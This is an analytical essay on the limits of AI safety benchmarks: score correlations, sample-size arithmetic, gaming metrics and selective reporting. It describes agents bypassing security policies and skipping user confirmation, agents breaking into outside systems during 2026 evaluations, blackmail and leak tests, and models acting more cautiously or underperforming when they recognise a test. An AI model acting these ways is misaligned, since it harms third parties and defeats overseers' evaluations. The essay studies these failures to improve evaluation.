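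Two other agent benchmarks correlated somewhat more strongly with avoiding blackmail and leaks: R-Judge (0.37), in which a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and InjecAgent (0.28), which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in tool output. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues stress that none of their outcomes estimates harm in deployment. AILuminate's jailbreak results are another reason for caution, since the two hazards with the lowest violation rates on plain requests had much higher rates under attack.

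The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, but it could still help predict it, because models with poor scores might have given many more unsafe answers.

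An agent can take unsafe steps while completing a task that don't show in the final result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that agents may bypass security policies or ignore a requirement to ask the user for confirmation. Such an agent can still earn full marks unless the tester reads the log of its actions or the scoring rules penalise the violation.

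Even a perfect score on a representative test leaves room for rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that evaluators should calculate which claims a clean result supports, given the harm rate and the number of prompts. If a model's true harm rate were 1%, it would have only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure:

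$$(1-0.01)^{520} \approx 0.005$$

A test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful replies is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% or more. But a model with a harm rate of one in 10,000 would pass the same test about 95% of the time and would still give about 100 harmful replies to a million similar requests. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 prompts with no harmful replies.

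### Three safety scores and the agent incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during security evaluations. Comparing these incidents with the components of three headline scores shows whether the scores test for this kind of behaviour.

| Score | What the model does | Closest component |
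|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | answers prompts and multiple-choice questions | HarmBench's cybercrime items |
| AILuminate | gives one reply to one prompt | prompts about non-violent crimes |
| Risk Index | answers questions and acts in text-based scenarios | harmful actions in text adventure games |

None of the three would have tested these actions directly. HarmBench has 67 cybercrime items, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, but they test whether a model refuses to help a person who asks. The incidents involved agents that had tools and went beyond their authorised task. The Risk Index's adventure games are the closest match, because the model chooses its own actions over many steps, but breaking the rules of a story is very different from attacking a working computer system.

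A component could predict incidents it doesn't resemble if, for example, models that reliably refuse harmful requests are also more careful with tools. The correlation of 0.13 between AgentHarm scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks gives little reason to expect this, although the sample was too small to rule it out. Anthropic's own audit isn't part of any of the three scores, but it resembles the incidents more closely, since its investigator can invent tools and its judge scores harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative.

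### Training on the test, and formulas that reward guessing

A safety score can also rise while behaviour outside the test stays the same. If a developer trains a model to refuse a benchmark's published prompts, the model may learn to refuse only that wording and still comply when someone phrases the request differently.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on data from Chatbot Arena affects scores on a similar test. Chatbot Arena is a capability leaderboard on which users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of the same kind of prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain could be real improvement at answering users, so a careful evaluator would also look at results on unrelated prompts. AILuminate's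 hidden prompts make direct training on the test harder, but a developer can still train on the public practice set, which comes from the same pool.

Some formulas reward a model for making no distinction at all. R-Judge has 571 records of agents' actions, of which 52.7% are unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If the share of unsafe records is π, a model that labels everything unsafe scores

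$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} \approx 0.69$$

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Their developers could raise these scores by making the models always give the same answer, which would make them useless as monitors. Averaging the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe ones avoids this problem, because such a model would then score 0.5.

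### Choosing which results to publish

Singh and colleagues also studied private testing on Chatbot Arena, using data from January 2024 to April 2025 on about two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

The highest of 27 ratings is partly due to luck, as is the best result Epoch AI chooses from several settings. If the versions were equally good and their ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real, and rating the winner again on fresh votes would show how much.

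The same companies also received more data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. They recommend permanently publishing every result, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once.

The leaderboard's operators publicly disputed the paper. Many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting people try models still in development. In December 2024, after the researchers had raised their concerns, the operators published a policy that committed them to showing models to users at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues say that large differences remained.

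Developers can also select which safety results to publish. A developer can run a benchmark on ten versions of a model and publish the best result, or leave out the benchmarks on which the model did badly. A publisher that tests every released model itself, as HELM does, prevents such omissions, but the publisher can't tell whether the developer chose the released version because it did well on the benchmark.

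### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if the prompt suggests that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experimenters have seen models perform worse in evaluations than in other settings. For refusal tests, the greater worry is that a model is more cautious during the test than with ordinary users.

The prompt Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to make models more cautious gives an idea of how far a score could move. When it applied to every item, the typical model's estimated ability rose by 1.69 on the scale of the item response formula. This raises the chance of passing an item with a slope of 1 from 50% to 84%. The prompt both mentioned a test and told the models to be cautious, so the experiment doesn't show how often models recognise tests unaided or what they do when they recognise one.

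Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests from ordinary users but 99% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of a benchmark's prompts as tests, it scores 91%. A successor that recognises 90% of them but is otherwise the same scores 97%. The score rises by six points, although both models still comply with one in five harmful requests from ordinary users.

Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because the model will recognise those too. Yu and colleagues recommend drawing test prompts from real conversations, which should make them harder to tell apart from ordinary use, although privacy rules limit how much of this data evaluators can get. Evaluators with a sample of real traffic could also score it with the benchmark's judge and compare how often the model refuses similar requests in the test and in use.
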